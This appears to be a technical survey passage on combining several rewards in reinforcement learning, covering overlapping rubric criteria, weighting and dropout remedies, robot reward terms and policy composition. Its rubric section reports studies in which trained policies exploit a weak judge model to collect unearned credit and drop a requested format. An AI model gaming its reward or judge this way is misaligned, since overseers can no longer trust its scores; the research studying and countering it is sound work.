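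A reversal made the policy in the team's math experiment drop the requested format. The reward for a correct answer had a weight of 1, and the reward for a correct answer in that format had a weight of 0.3. At step 10, 67.5% of answers were correct and 66.6% were both correct and formatted, so fewer than 1% were correct without the format. At those averages, whitening gives the rare unformatted correct answers about eight times the advantage of the formatted ones. The format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 by step 500. Accuracy rose to 0.81, compared with 0.86 under GDPO.

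The running average kept the reversal in effect because it started near 0.98 and couldn't drop below 0.55 before step 58 unless new batches had negative correlations. By step 50, the format reward had already fallen to 0.28.

In the tool-calling runs with three and four rewards, the estimated correlation between format and length at times reached 1.000, yet training didn't collapse. Among answers that passed the gate, the length reward varied only between 0.61 and about 0.76, so the policy had little to gain by lowering it. In the math run, however, the policy could drop the format without losing accuracy. The damage from a reversal therefore depends on how easily the policy can give up the reversed reward. Two trained reward models might diverge in many ways that a policy could find, but Olaleye and colleagues did not test any.

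### Rubric criteria that repeat each other

In a rubric, overlap comes from how the criteria are worded. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two answers about longer hours. The first explains the benefits and drawbacks. The second is less informative, but it scores higher under equal weights because it makes a recommendation that satisfies three overlapping criteria.

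*Rubric Dropout* gives a real example from a medical training set. The question is about the typical age range for nursemaid's elbow, a common childhood injury, and the rubric has 16 criteria. One requires the answer to note that the injury becomes much less common after age five and very rare after seven. Another requires it to explain that incidence falls sharply after about five. A third requires a separate section, titled "Upper Age Limit", that repeats the first point. Two other criteria, however, require a brief and focused answer. Rubrics in this set have about 30 criteria on average, so a policy can earn a good deal of its reward by restating a few facts.

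### What policies learn to exploit

Criteria also overlap because one judge model usually checks them all. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measures how far a policy exploits that judge's errors. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Every 25 steps, they calculated what share of the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met a panel of three frontier models unanimously rejected.

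| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weaker judge, most of the credit the policy was learning to get was unearned. Its score on HealthBench, a separate medical test, peaked at 0.293 at step 200, and by step 450 it had lost a quarter of its improvement. The policy trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end, when it reached 0.316. In the medical setting with the weaker judge, models of 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise in unearned credit.

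Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type of mistake. In 36.0% of cases, the answer met only part of a criterion with several requirements. In 34.6%, the judge accepted something that the answer only implied. In the other 29.4%, it accepted a related idea or a general match in topic. The weaker judge made about seven times as many errors as the stronger one, but in nearly the same proportions, and the mix hardly changed during training.

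A judge that accepts a topic match as meeting a criterion may credit one vague paragraph under many criteria, even ones worded quite differently. This shared flaw adds up across components, and comparing the text of the criteria would not reveal the overlap.

A better judge only partly solved the problem. Judges who used the rubric still preferred the trained model, while those who rated answers without it preferred the original. The trained model improved mainly on completeness and other criteria for whether something is present, but its factual correctness, conciseness and relevance declined.

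### Dropping similar criteria together

*Rubric Dropout* found a similar divergence when it trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. On HealthBench's harder questions, the score from a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%.

The proposed remedy removes a random share of the criteria from the reward at each step. All answers to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. The table gives the stronger judge's average score on questions outside the training set, measured late in training.

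| Share of criteria dropped | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 29.2% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 30.1% | 57.4% |

The peak scores differed much less, so dropout mainly slowed the decline. Stopping the ordinary science run at its peak of 67.5% would have given a better model than continuing with dropout, but a developer would need the stronger judge to know when to stop.

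Overlap weakens this remedy because a near copy of a dropped criterion usually stays in the reward. From answers to eight science prompts, the team estimated that dropping half of the criteria individually removed only 20% of the reward's variance, compared with 50% if the criteria were uncorrelated. Block Dropout therefore uses a language model's text embeddings to group criteria with similar wording, then drops or keeps each group as a unit. The team estimated that this would raise the variance removed to about 30%.

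Block Dropout scored higher than ordinary dropout in both subjects at all three model sizes, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. Almost every figure comes from a single run. In the one setting where the team repeated its runs, the two ordinary-dropout runs scored 23.1% and 26.2%, a gap larger than any reported gain. The 2.8-point gain comes from that setting and shrinks to less than 1 point when both pairs of runs are averaged. The consistent direction of the gains is better evidence for Block Dropout than the size of any one gain.

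Dropout doesn't correct double counting because, before GRPO's normalization, it scales every criterion's expected contribution by the same factor. A requirement that appears three times still has three times the weight on average. Dropout's benefit is that the policy can't rely on any requirement being rewarded at every step.

### Weights from correlation and from importance

*MatrixReward* changes the weights themselves. A judge model compares every pair of eight answers under each criterion, which gives each answer a win rate per criterion. Criterion k then receives a weight in proportion to

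σ_k · Σ_{j≠k} (1 − ρ_kj)

where σ_k measures how widely the win rates vary and ρ_kj is their correlation with those for criterion j. Suppose three criteria are identical, a fourth is unrelated, and all vary equally. Each copy gets a sum of 1 and the fourth criterion gets 3, so the copies share half the weight, as they would if the developer had merged them. In longer rubrics, the formula corrects less. With five unrelated criteria, the three copies together get 30% of the weight, compared with 38% under equal weights and 17% after merging.

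The language model that wrote the rubric supplies the importance weights that the method mixes in. The method also replaces the weighted sum with a reward based on each answer's distance from two profiles, one made of the group's best result on every criterion and the other of its worst. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with several variants of the method and averaged its scores on four tests of open-ended writing and conversation.

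| Variant | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full method | 63.0 |
| Assigned importance weights only | 60.2 |
| Weights from variation, ignoring correlation | 61.5 |
| Plain weighted sum | 59.8 |
| Distance that whitens the criteria | 61.1 |

Taking correlation into account seems to help, although the variant that ignores it also measures variation differently. The whitened distance did worse than the ordinary one. *MatrixReward* explains that whitening downweights quality that several criteria share and emphasizes what is specific to each. When good answers tend to do well on every criterion, this shared quality is probably the most useful information in the scores.

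Most of the method's lead over other approaches came from comparing answers in pairs. When the judge scored each answer separately, the average fell to 57.9, compared with 56.1 for the best existing method of that kind. Comparing in pairs takes 112 judge calls per group instead of 8. The same model judged answers in both training and testing, so part of the gain could reflect its particular preferences.

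Yang and colleagues estimate the importance of each criterion and ignore correlation. A language model reads the prompt and picks the more important criterion in every pair. It compares each pair in both orders, and a preference counts only if the two results agree. The preferred criterion should then have a fixed multiple, α, of the other's weight. Some comparisons contradict each other, so the method uses the weights that fit them best, which are the principal eigenvector of the table of ratios. If the contradictions are too large, the model repeats its comparisons once.

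Yang and colleagues tested these weights on six sets of answer pairs with known preferences. Importance weights improved accuracy over equal weights by an average of 2.6 percentage points. One of the rival methods, the correlation-corrected weighting by Shen and colleagues, improved it by 1.7 points, and had already outperformed equal weights in that group's own tests. But Yang and colleagues chose α separately for each test, which favors their method. They also trained three policies with each set of weights. The table gives the policies' win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for answer length.

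| Policy | Before training | Equal weights | Correlation-corrected | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 16.7% | 19.1% | 20.4% | 23.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 30.1% | 33.8% | 36.5% | 37.7% |
| Qwen3 4B | 42.1% | 43.7% | 45.8% | 46.4% |

Importance weights don't necessarily discount copies. The model may rate two overlapping criteria as equally important, and then both keep their full weight. If an essential criterion is twice as important as each of three copies, the copies still have 60% of the total weight. The method works on the example about longer hours only if the model rates the repeated criteria as less important. The method's success suggests that unequal importance distorts rubric scores at least as much as repetition does.

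### Criteria that depend on each other

Some criteria make sense only when another one holds. An answer shouldn't earn full credit for using evidence, for instance, if its facts are wrong. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* uses its title phrase for rewards or penalties that count even though the condition behind them is missing. Its method, GEAR, represents these conditions as a graph for each rubric, built before training. The score p_i of a criterion then becomes

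q_i = p_i · Π ( q_j + (1 − q_j) λ_ji )

The product covers every criterion j that criterion i depends on. The constant λ is the share of criterion i's credit that remains if criterion j fails. It is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 if criterion i doesn't apply at all without criterion j. Suppose sound facts are a strong prerequisite for using evidence, and the judge gives an answer 0.9 for evidence but only 0.2 for facts. The evidence score falls to 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2), or about 0.32.

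| Way of combining criteria | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Strict gate | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

The figures average three tests of medical, writing and legal tasks, with three runs each. On the medical test, a graph with randomly rearranged links did worse than the plain sum, so the gain requires the right dependencies. Writing the conditions into the criteria, without any graph, recovered a little over half of the improvement.

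GEAR removed 96.5% of the credit that dependent criteria received when their conditions were not met, but it also removed much legitimate credit. Where the judge marked both criteria as met, the dependent one kept an average of 27% of its score under GEAR and 19% under the strict gate. On cases that people had labeled, it kept 65% under GEAR and 23% under the strict gate.

Like a gated reward, this remedy adds overlap on purpose. A factual error now lowers the accuracy score and the score for every criterion that relies on accuracy.

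Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, treat the criteria as questions on an exam. Item response theory, which testing agencies use to score exams, assumes that each answer has a single hidden quality z and meets criterion j with probability

Φ( a_j (z − b_j) )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The difficulty b_j is the quality at which an answer has a 50% chance of passing, and the discrimination a_j sets how sharply that chance rises with quality. A small network predicts both from the text of the prompt and criterion, and training updates it as the policy changes. The reward is the value of z that best explains the pattern of passes and failures, given a normal prior, so two answers that meet the same number of criteria can receive different rewards.

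The model assumes that criteria are independent once z is known, but copies of a criterion violate this assumption. With a standard normal prior, passing one criterion with a = 1 and b = 0 gives an estimated quality of 0.51, but passing three copies of it gives 0.94, as if the answer had passed three separate tests. Yazdani and colleagues checked the assumption and found that quality accounted for 73% to 85% of the dependence between criteria. Most of the remaining redundancy was among similarly worded criteria, which are the source of repeated credit.

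A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 policy trained this way met 75.1% of criteria on average, compared with 73.4% for GRPO with ordinary points. The difference was −0.2 points for a smaller Qwen model and +0.1 for a Llama model, with one run each. The method more clearly reduces the amount of judging needed, because it can predict which criteria would reveal most about the current answers and judge only those. With half the criteria judged, the 4-billion-parameter policy scored within 0.1 points of GRPO with all of them. The selection also relies on the independence assumption, so it has no direct way to skip a copy of a criterion it has already judged.

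The same experiment included POW3R, an existing method that gives more weight to criteria on which the current answers differ. It beat ordinary GRPO by 0.9 points. But in *Rubric Dropout*, a simplified version of POW3R scored 27.0% on the medical test, below the 28.2% for training with no remedy. Yazdani and colleagues measured how many criteria the answers met, using criteria like those in training, while *Rubric Dropout* used a stronger judge and new criteria. A policy that exploits its rubric could do well on the first measure and badly on the second.

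### Choosing between merging, down-weighting and whitening

These remedies treat plain repetition very differently. Suppose a designer gives equal weight to the four criteria in a rubric. Three are nearly identical and state the same property, and the fourth states an unrelated one.

| Remedy | Share of the weight on the repeated property |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| Block Dropout, when the group is kept | 75% |
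| Importance weights, if all four criteria seem equally important | 75% |
| Whitening | 63% |
| *MatrixReward*'s correlation weights | 50% |
| Merging | 50% |

Merging is the best choice for components that the designer recognizes as measuring the same thing. For reward models, this means averaging their scores and giving the average a single weight, which keeps the benefit of an ensemble and can't turn a weight negative. Olaleye and colleagues recommend merging near copies or at least leaving them unwhitened. The argument for merging is algebraic, since none of these experiments compared a policy trained on merged components with one trained on separate ones.

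Down-weighting is better for partial overlap, where each component adds something. It has the most experimental support, including Yang and colleagues' finding that correlation-corrected weights improved accuracy and trained policies. But importance weights did better in the same tests, and a high correlation alone doesn't prove double counting. A designer could therefore set the weights by importance and use correlations to find pairs of criteria worth rereading.

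For two components with equal weights, whitening is equivalent to down-weighting because it reduces both weights by the same factor. With unequal weights, the evidence is against whitening. It did not improve held-out accuracy in WAS-PO's tests, and it trained the math policy to abandon a reward that the designer wanted. Olaleye and colleagues propose calculating v at every step and setting any negative weight to zero, but they have not tested this safeguard. They advise against whitening a safety reward unless something prevents its weight from becoming negative.

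## Composing rewards, values and policies in robotics

Robot engineers write many reward terms and add them together before training, and they also combine skills that robots have already learned. Overlap among the reward terms changes the goal that the policy learns to pursue. A policy made by combining trained policies may also perform worse than the best policy for the combined goal.

### Rewards with a dozen terms

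A walking robot's reward usually has terms for following the commanded speed, saving energy, moving smoothly and placing the feet well. *Attention-Based Map Encoding for Learning Generalized Legged Locomotion* (2025) uses 14 terms for the four-legged ANYmal-D and 16 for the humanoid GR-1. For several small quadrupeds, the penalty weights in *Bridging the Gap* (2026) range in size from 2 for vertical speed to 0.00000025 for joint acceleration. The acceleration weight is tiny mainly because of units. If the squared accelerations of all the joints add up to a million, the penalty is 0.25.

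Reward terms can also overlap. *FT-WBC* (2026), which trains legged robots that also handle objects, has separate terms for foot clearance, contact force, contact velocity, collisions and slipping. A robot that catches its foot on the edge of a step could incur several of these penalties at once.

### An audit of driving rewards

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined the rewards in 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to drive cars. One of their eight checks is for double counting. For example, penalties for collisions and repair costs both cover damage to the car, but neither is redundant, because the first also covers injuries and the second ordinary wear. They propose splitting the collision penalty into harm to people, harm to other objects and damage to the car, and dropping the last.

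Of the nine papers for which the researchers could calculate total rewards, seven used rewards that gave a higher total to a car that crashes halfway to its destination than to one that never leaves its parking space.

The researchers also calculated, for each reward, how often a car could crash before staying parked scored better than driving. Suppose a car earns 100 points over a 10-kilometer trip and loses 150 if it crashes. A trip that ends in a crash halfway scores −100, so driving breaks even with parking when half of all trips end in a crash, or about one crash every 15 kilometers. For driving to break even at one crash every million kilometers, the penalty would have to be about 10 million points.

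Even the strictest of the nine rewards would have allowed about 2,000 times as many crashes as the researchers' rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States. One of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world safety doesn't apply. For the other eight, counting repair costs twice would be a minor error by comparison.

The reward functions in at least 13 of the 19 papers rewarded a way of driving, such as staying near the center of the lane, in addition to its results. Knox and colleagues explain that trading one term for another can be worthwhile if both measure real outcomes and have the right weights. But if a term only rewards behavior that usually goes with good driving, a policy can earn more of it while driving worse.

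All eight teams that described their design process had adjusted their rewards by trial and error. This can compensate for overlap, but Knox and colleagues warn that the tuned rewards may suit only the algorithm and length of training the team used. The right weight can also change as the policy improves. A realistic crash penalty could teach a policy early in training never to move, so Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value during training.

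### Constraints in place of reward terms

Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) wanted to avoid this tuning, which they say often takes several months for a legged robot. In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, they kept three reward terms and turned the other requirements into more than ten constraints, such as limits on joint angles and a trotting gait. They trained controllers for six four-legged robots and one two-legged robot, and had to tune only one reward coefficient.

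Instead of Lagrange multipliers, which they considered unstable, they used a logarithmic barrier. In its basic form, this method maximizes

average reward + (1/t) · Σ log( dᵢ − cᵢ )

Here cᵢ is the average cost that constraint i limits, dᵢ is the limit, and t sets how sharp the barrier is. The slope of each logarithm gives that cost an effective weight of 1 / ( t (dᵢ − cᵢ) ). When the average cost rises from 0.5 below its limit to 0.05 below it, the weight becomes ten times as large. The logarithm is undefined once the cost exceeds the limit, so the algorithm adapts the limits to the current policy's performance and guides the policy toward the required region.

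Under this method, duplicating a constraint makes the robot more cautious, but the effect disappears as t grows. Suppose the robot gains g points of reward for each unit of cost it accepts. The best policy's cost is then 1/(tg) below the limit with one barrier and 2/(tg) below it with two copies.

*Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) adjusts the ratio of reward to penalty more directly, lowering it as a robot approaches a limit and raising it when the robot is safely away. A 60-kilogram quadruped learned with almost no violations of its limits and earned up to 50% more of its main reward than with comparable methods. In another test, a physical quadruped learned to walk from scratch within an hour without falling.

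These studies show that constraints reduce tuning and can prevent violations, but not how much of the benefit comes from removing overlap. Constraints also have an advantage unrelated to overlap, because an engineer can read a joint's limit from the robot's specifications, whereas a penalty weight has no such physical meaning.

### Several rewards as evidence about one

Engineers can also write several complete rewards and treat each as evidence about what they want. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) noticed that changing a reward to fix a robot's behavior in one setting often makes its behavior worse in another. They asked designers to write a separate reward for each training environment, then inferred a single reward that could explain them all.

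Let θ be the weights of the true reward and θᵢ the weights that a designer chose for environment i. Their method assumes that the designer tends to choose weights that lead to good behavior there:

P(θᵢ | θ) ∝ exp( b · R(ξᵢ; θ) )

The robot follows the path ξᵢ under the chosen weights, R is the true reward for that path, and b sets how skilled the method assumes the designer is. Multiplying these probabilities across all environments, and by a prior for θ, gives a distribution over possible true rewards.

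Ratner and colleagues compared this with writing one reward for all the environments. In one study, 30 people set rewards for navigating five grid maps. In the other, 60 people set four weights for a seven-jointed arm that had to move around a person, a vase and a table. On average, the separate method took 51.4% less time, and participants rated it 84.6% higher for ease of use. In new environments, the inferred reward also led to 69.8% less regret, which is the true reward a robot loses by not taking the best path.

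The participants saw the path they were supposed to produce, which made the task easier than real reward design. In follow-up tests on grid maps, the method helped most when each map contained three or four of the five types of terrain. When every map contained all five, the method did about as well as writing a single reward. These results support splitting up a reward when each part is easier to judge alone, as when labelers rate safety only on risky prompts.

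### How dependent evidence becomes overconfident

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the designed rewards are independent given the true reward. The exact formula would use the probability of each reward given the true one *and* the rewards already counted. If a designer copied the settings from the previous map, that probability would be 1 and the copy would add no evidence, but the independence assumption treats the copy as new evidence.

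As in an ensemble of reward models, averaging removes less error when the errors are correlated. If five designed rewards each estimate the same weight and their errors correlate at 0.6, a 95% interval calculated as if the errors were independent would contain the true weight only 71% of the time.

This overconfidence may not change what the robot does. Ratner and colleagues planned with the average of the distribution, which stays the same if all five rewards are equally correlated and the prior is flat. Overconfidence matters more if the robot uses its uncertainty to decide when to be careful or ask a person. The average can also change if some rewards are duplicated more than others, because a copied reward gains weight just as a repeated rubric criterion does.

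### Sources that conflict

*Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) studies how to combine two sources that disagree because at least one rests on a wrong assumption. In the paper's example, Alice says she wants avocado toast but nearly always chooses cake. Multiplying the evidence from the two sources works badly here because every possible reward is very unlikely according to one or the other.

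Suppose two sources estimate a weight at 0 and 6, each with normally distributed errors and a variance of 1. Multiplying the two distributions gives a mean of 3 and a variance of 0.5, the same variance as if both estimates had been 3. Under the combined distribution, there is only about a 0.5% chance that the true weight is within 1 point of either estimate, even though one of them may be right.

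Krasheninnikov and colleagues' alternative, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), combines behavior instead of weights. It simulates agents that follow one reward or the other in varying proportions, then finds rewards that would explain each mixture. They proved that following any of these rewards gives at least as much true reward as following the worse of the two originals.

One test of MIRD used a small simulated kitchen. One reward gave 3 points for cake, the other gave 3 for toast, and both gave 1 for pasta. MIRD treats cake and toast as the possible goals, so a cautious agent makes dough, which both require. But if each reward were wrong about its highest-scoring food, pasta would be best, and making dough would use up the flour needed for it. A variant that mixes the rewards one feature at a time keeps the flour but is less decisive.

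MIRD handles disagreement better than shared error. If both rewards lead to the same behavior on some feature, every reward that MIRD infers also leads to that behavior, even if it is a mistake. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that combining sources that leave different things uncertain narrows down the true reward. It adds that most sources seem to leave similar things uncertain within a single environment, and that using several environments could help.

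### Reward models trained on robot videos

Robotics researchers have also begun to train separate reward models. In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained three from the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen vision-language model. One predicts which of two video frames is closer to the goal, one scores progress on a scale from 0 to 1, and one predicts whether the task is complete.

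All three models learned from videos from the same 24 sources, with labels based on time. Later frames are labelled as further along, so if a robot fumbles halfway through a video, all three models can learn the same error. Wu and colleagues don't assume that the three outputs are on comparable scales. In simulation, each model used alone improved on a policy that had only imitated demonstrations, and the progress model helped most.

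The progress model's ratings had an average error of 0.30, which is higher than the 0.27 it would get by always answering 0.5 if the test frames were spread evenly over each video. The ratings can still help by putting frames in roughly the right order. A developer who wants to add the three rewards should first check how often they make the same mistakes.

### An exact way to combine finished policies

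Once a robot has learned several skills, engineers may want to combine them without further training. Todorov, in *Compositionality of optimal control laws* (2009), found a class of problems where this works exactly. Without control, the system moves from state x to state x′ with probability p(x′ | x). A controller can replace p with any transition probabilities u that allow only moves possible under p, and it incurs a cost equal to the KL divergence of u from p. Each state also has a running cost q(x), and the state where the task ends has a final cost f.

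Let v(x) be the lowest expected total cost from state x onward, and let z(x) = exp(−v(x)). Then

exp(q(x)) · z(x) = Σ p(x′ | x) · z(x′)

This equation is linear in z. If several tasks have the same p and q and end in the same set of states, a weighted sum of their solutions therefore solves a new task. The new task's final cost is

f = −log Σ w_k exp(−f_k)

The best policy for it is a mixture of the old policies, with weights that depend on the state:

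u(x′ | x) = Σ m_k(x) · u_k(x′ | x), where m_k(x) = w_k z_k(x) / Σ w_j z_j(x)

A low final cost on any one task makes f low, so the new goal is to achieve one task *or* another. Todorov combined two controllers for a simulated arm, each trained to reach a different target. The combined controller moved the hand to one of the targets and could switch to the other if something pushed the hand off course.

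Duplicates do less harm in this mixture than in a sum. If both tasks are the same and each has a weight of 1, the final cost is f₁ − log 2, whereas a sum would give 2f₁. The constant doesn't affect the best policy. If the mixture also includes a different task, the copy doubles the first task's weight.

### Averaging the values of two skills

Robots more often have to satisfy two goals at once, such as stacking a block *and* avoiding an obstacle. Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, combined skills for this purpose by averaging their Q-functions. A Q-function gives the expected total of future rewards after taking action a in state s. Their training method, soft Q-learning, also rewards randomness, which gives policies of the form

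π_k(a | s) ∝ exp( Q_k(s, a) / α )

where α sets how random the policy is. If a task lasts only one step, averaging the Q-functions gives exactly the right answer for the average of the two rewards. In longer tasks, it overestimates future rewards because each Q-function assumes that its own policy will choose the later actions.

With α at 1, the overestimate at a single later state is

−log Σ √( π₁(a | s) · π₂(a | s) )

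The overestimate is half the Rényi divergence of order ½, a measure of how much the policies disagree. It is zero when they agree. If one policy chooses between two actions with probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the other reverses them, the overestimate is 0.51. At 99% and 1%, it is 1.61. Haarnoja and colleagues used this divergence, added up over later steps, to bound how far the combined policy can fall short of the best one. They consider the bound quite loose, but it explains why policies that leave several options open combine better than ones that always choose the same action.

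They tested the method on a real Sawyer arm, with ten trials per policy. The policy trained to avoid the obstacle never stacked the block. The policy trained to stack the block hit the obstacle every time and succeeded in 30% of trials. The combined policy avoided the obstacle and stacked the block in all ten trials. Both original policies had learned to move toward the target block, so this part of the reward counted in both. That overlap probably helped, because it made most of their movements similar.

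### When each component expects to be in charge

Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, studied a similar design in which each component has its own reward and Q-function. A central arbitrator adds the Q-values and chooses the action with the highest total. They showed that the combined behavior is not optimal when the components use Q-learning, because each one assumes that it will choose the best future actions for its own reward. The behavior is optimal with Sarsa, because each component learns from the actions that the whole system actually takes.

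Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, give an example of how Q-learning fails. A robot can wait or go to one of two goals, each worth 1 point to a different component. Reaching either goal ends the task, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Each component values waiting at 0.9 because its estimate assumes the robot will go to that component's goal on the next step. Waiting therefore totals 1.8, compared with 1 for going to either goal, so the robot waits forever. With Sarsa, the components would learn that waiting earns nothing.

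The mistake comes from adding up each component's best possible future, although the robot can have only one future. Heavier discounting reduces the error. Laroche and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a discount factor γ of at most ⅓ prevents such traps in a game with four possible moves, but the robot then hardly plans ahead. Assuming random future actions also avoids the traps, but makes the components too cautious near danger.

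Learning from the system's actual actions doesn't correct differences in scale. In *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, Simpkins and Isbell (2019) trained a simulated rabbit with one component for finding food and another for avoiding a wolf. When they multiplied the wolf component's reward by 10, the system that summed the components' outputs performed worse. Their alternative, which was unaffected by the change, uses a separate reward for the rabbit's overall success to learn which component should choose each action. But that overall reward was also the test score, so the alternative used information that the summed system lacked.

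### Counting the starting policy once

Another form of double counting appears when developers multiply policies that all started from the same one. Training with a KL penalty ideally gives each policy the form

π_k ∝ π₀ · exp(r_k / β)

where π₀ is the starting policy. Multiplying K of them gives

π₁ · π₂ · … · π_K ∝ π₀^K · exp( Σ r_k / β )

The rewards add up as intended, but the starting policy counts K times. The policy for the summed reward contains it only once, so the developer has to divide by the other K − 1 copies:

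π ∝ π₁ · π₂ · … · π_K / π₀^(K−1)

Suppose the starting policy uses a familiar grip 90% of the time and an unusual one the other 10%. Three reward models each score the unusual grip 1 point higher, and β is 1.

| Way of combining the three policies | Share of unusual grips |
|---|---|
| Product | 3% |
| Product divided by two copies of the starting policy | 69% |
| Geometric mean | 23% |

The plain product almost never uses the grip that all three rewards favor, because it counts the starting policy's bias against that grip three times. The geometric mean counts the starting policy once but also averages the rewards, so their combined effect is only a third as strong.

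*Compose Your Policies!* (2025) combines pretrained robot policies by taking a weighted sum of their scores (the gradients of their log probabilities). Because the weights sum to 1, this would count a starting point shared by the policies once, as the geometric mean does. *Factored Diffusion Policies* (2026) learns the effects of separate task features and then adds them, assuming that the features are approximately independent given the action. If two features affect the action in the same way, the sum can count that effect twice.

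Dividing by the starting policy π₀ doesn't remove overlap between the rewards themselves. Also, if π₀ gives an action a very small probability, a small error in that probability can greatly change the result. The division isn't needed in Haarnoja and colleagues' method, which in effect starts from a policy that gives every action the same probability.

### Which results apply to language models

The correction for the starting policy also applies to language models, because it follows from the exponential tilt and does not depend on the type of output. The warning about dependent evidence applies too, since two reward models trained on the same labels are no more independent than a designer's reward and a copy of it.

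Todorov's conditions fit language models better than many robots, because a language model can produce any distribution of next tokens, while a motor can't produce every distribution of next positions. Training with a KL penalty has the same form, with the starting model as p, no running cost, and −r/β as the final cost. The exact mixture amounts to choosing one of the trained models at random, with suitable odds, and letting it write the whole answer. But mixing a helpful model with a harmless one this way gives answers that are helpful *or* harmless, when developers usually want both.

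To get both qualities, a developer could multiply the models' probabilities and divide out the extra copies of the starting model's probabilities. This is exact for complete answers, but models write one token at a time. Suppose β is 1, each answer has two tokens that can each be A or B, and the starting model makes all four answers equally likely.

| Answer | First reward | Second reward | Total |
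|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| AB | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| BA | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| BB | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best policy for the summed reward starts with A 42% of the time. Combining the two models' probabilities one token at a time produces A first 95% of the time, even after dividing by the starting model's probabilities. Each model gives A a high probability as if that model alone would choose the second token, which is the same mistake that keeps the robot waiting between two goals. Training one model on the summed reward avoids this problem.

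Other results depend more on the physical task. Joint limits and collisions are well defined and a simulator can measure them, while a helpfulness score has no natural limit. The Sawyer arm could also go around the obstacle and still stack the block. Ten successful trials on that task are weak evidence about combining rewards for qualities such as brevity and completeness, which often conflict because a more complete answer takes more words.
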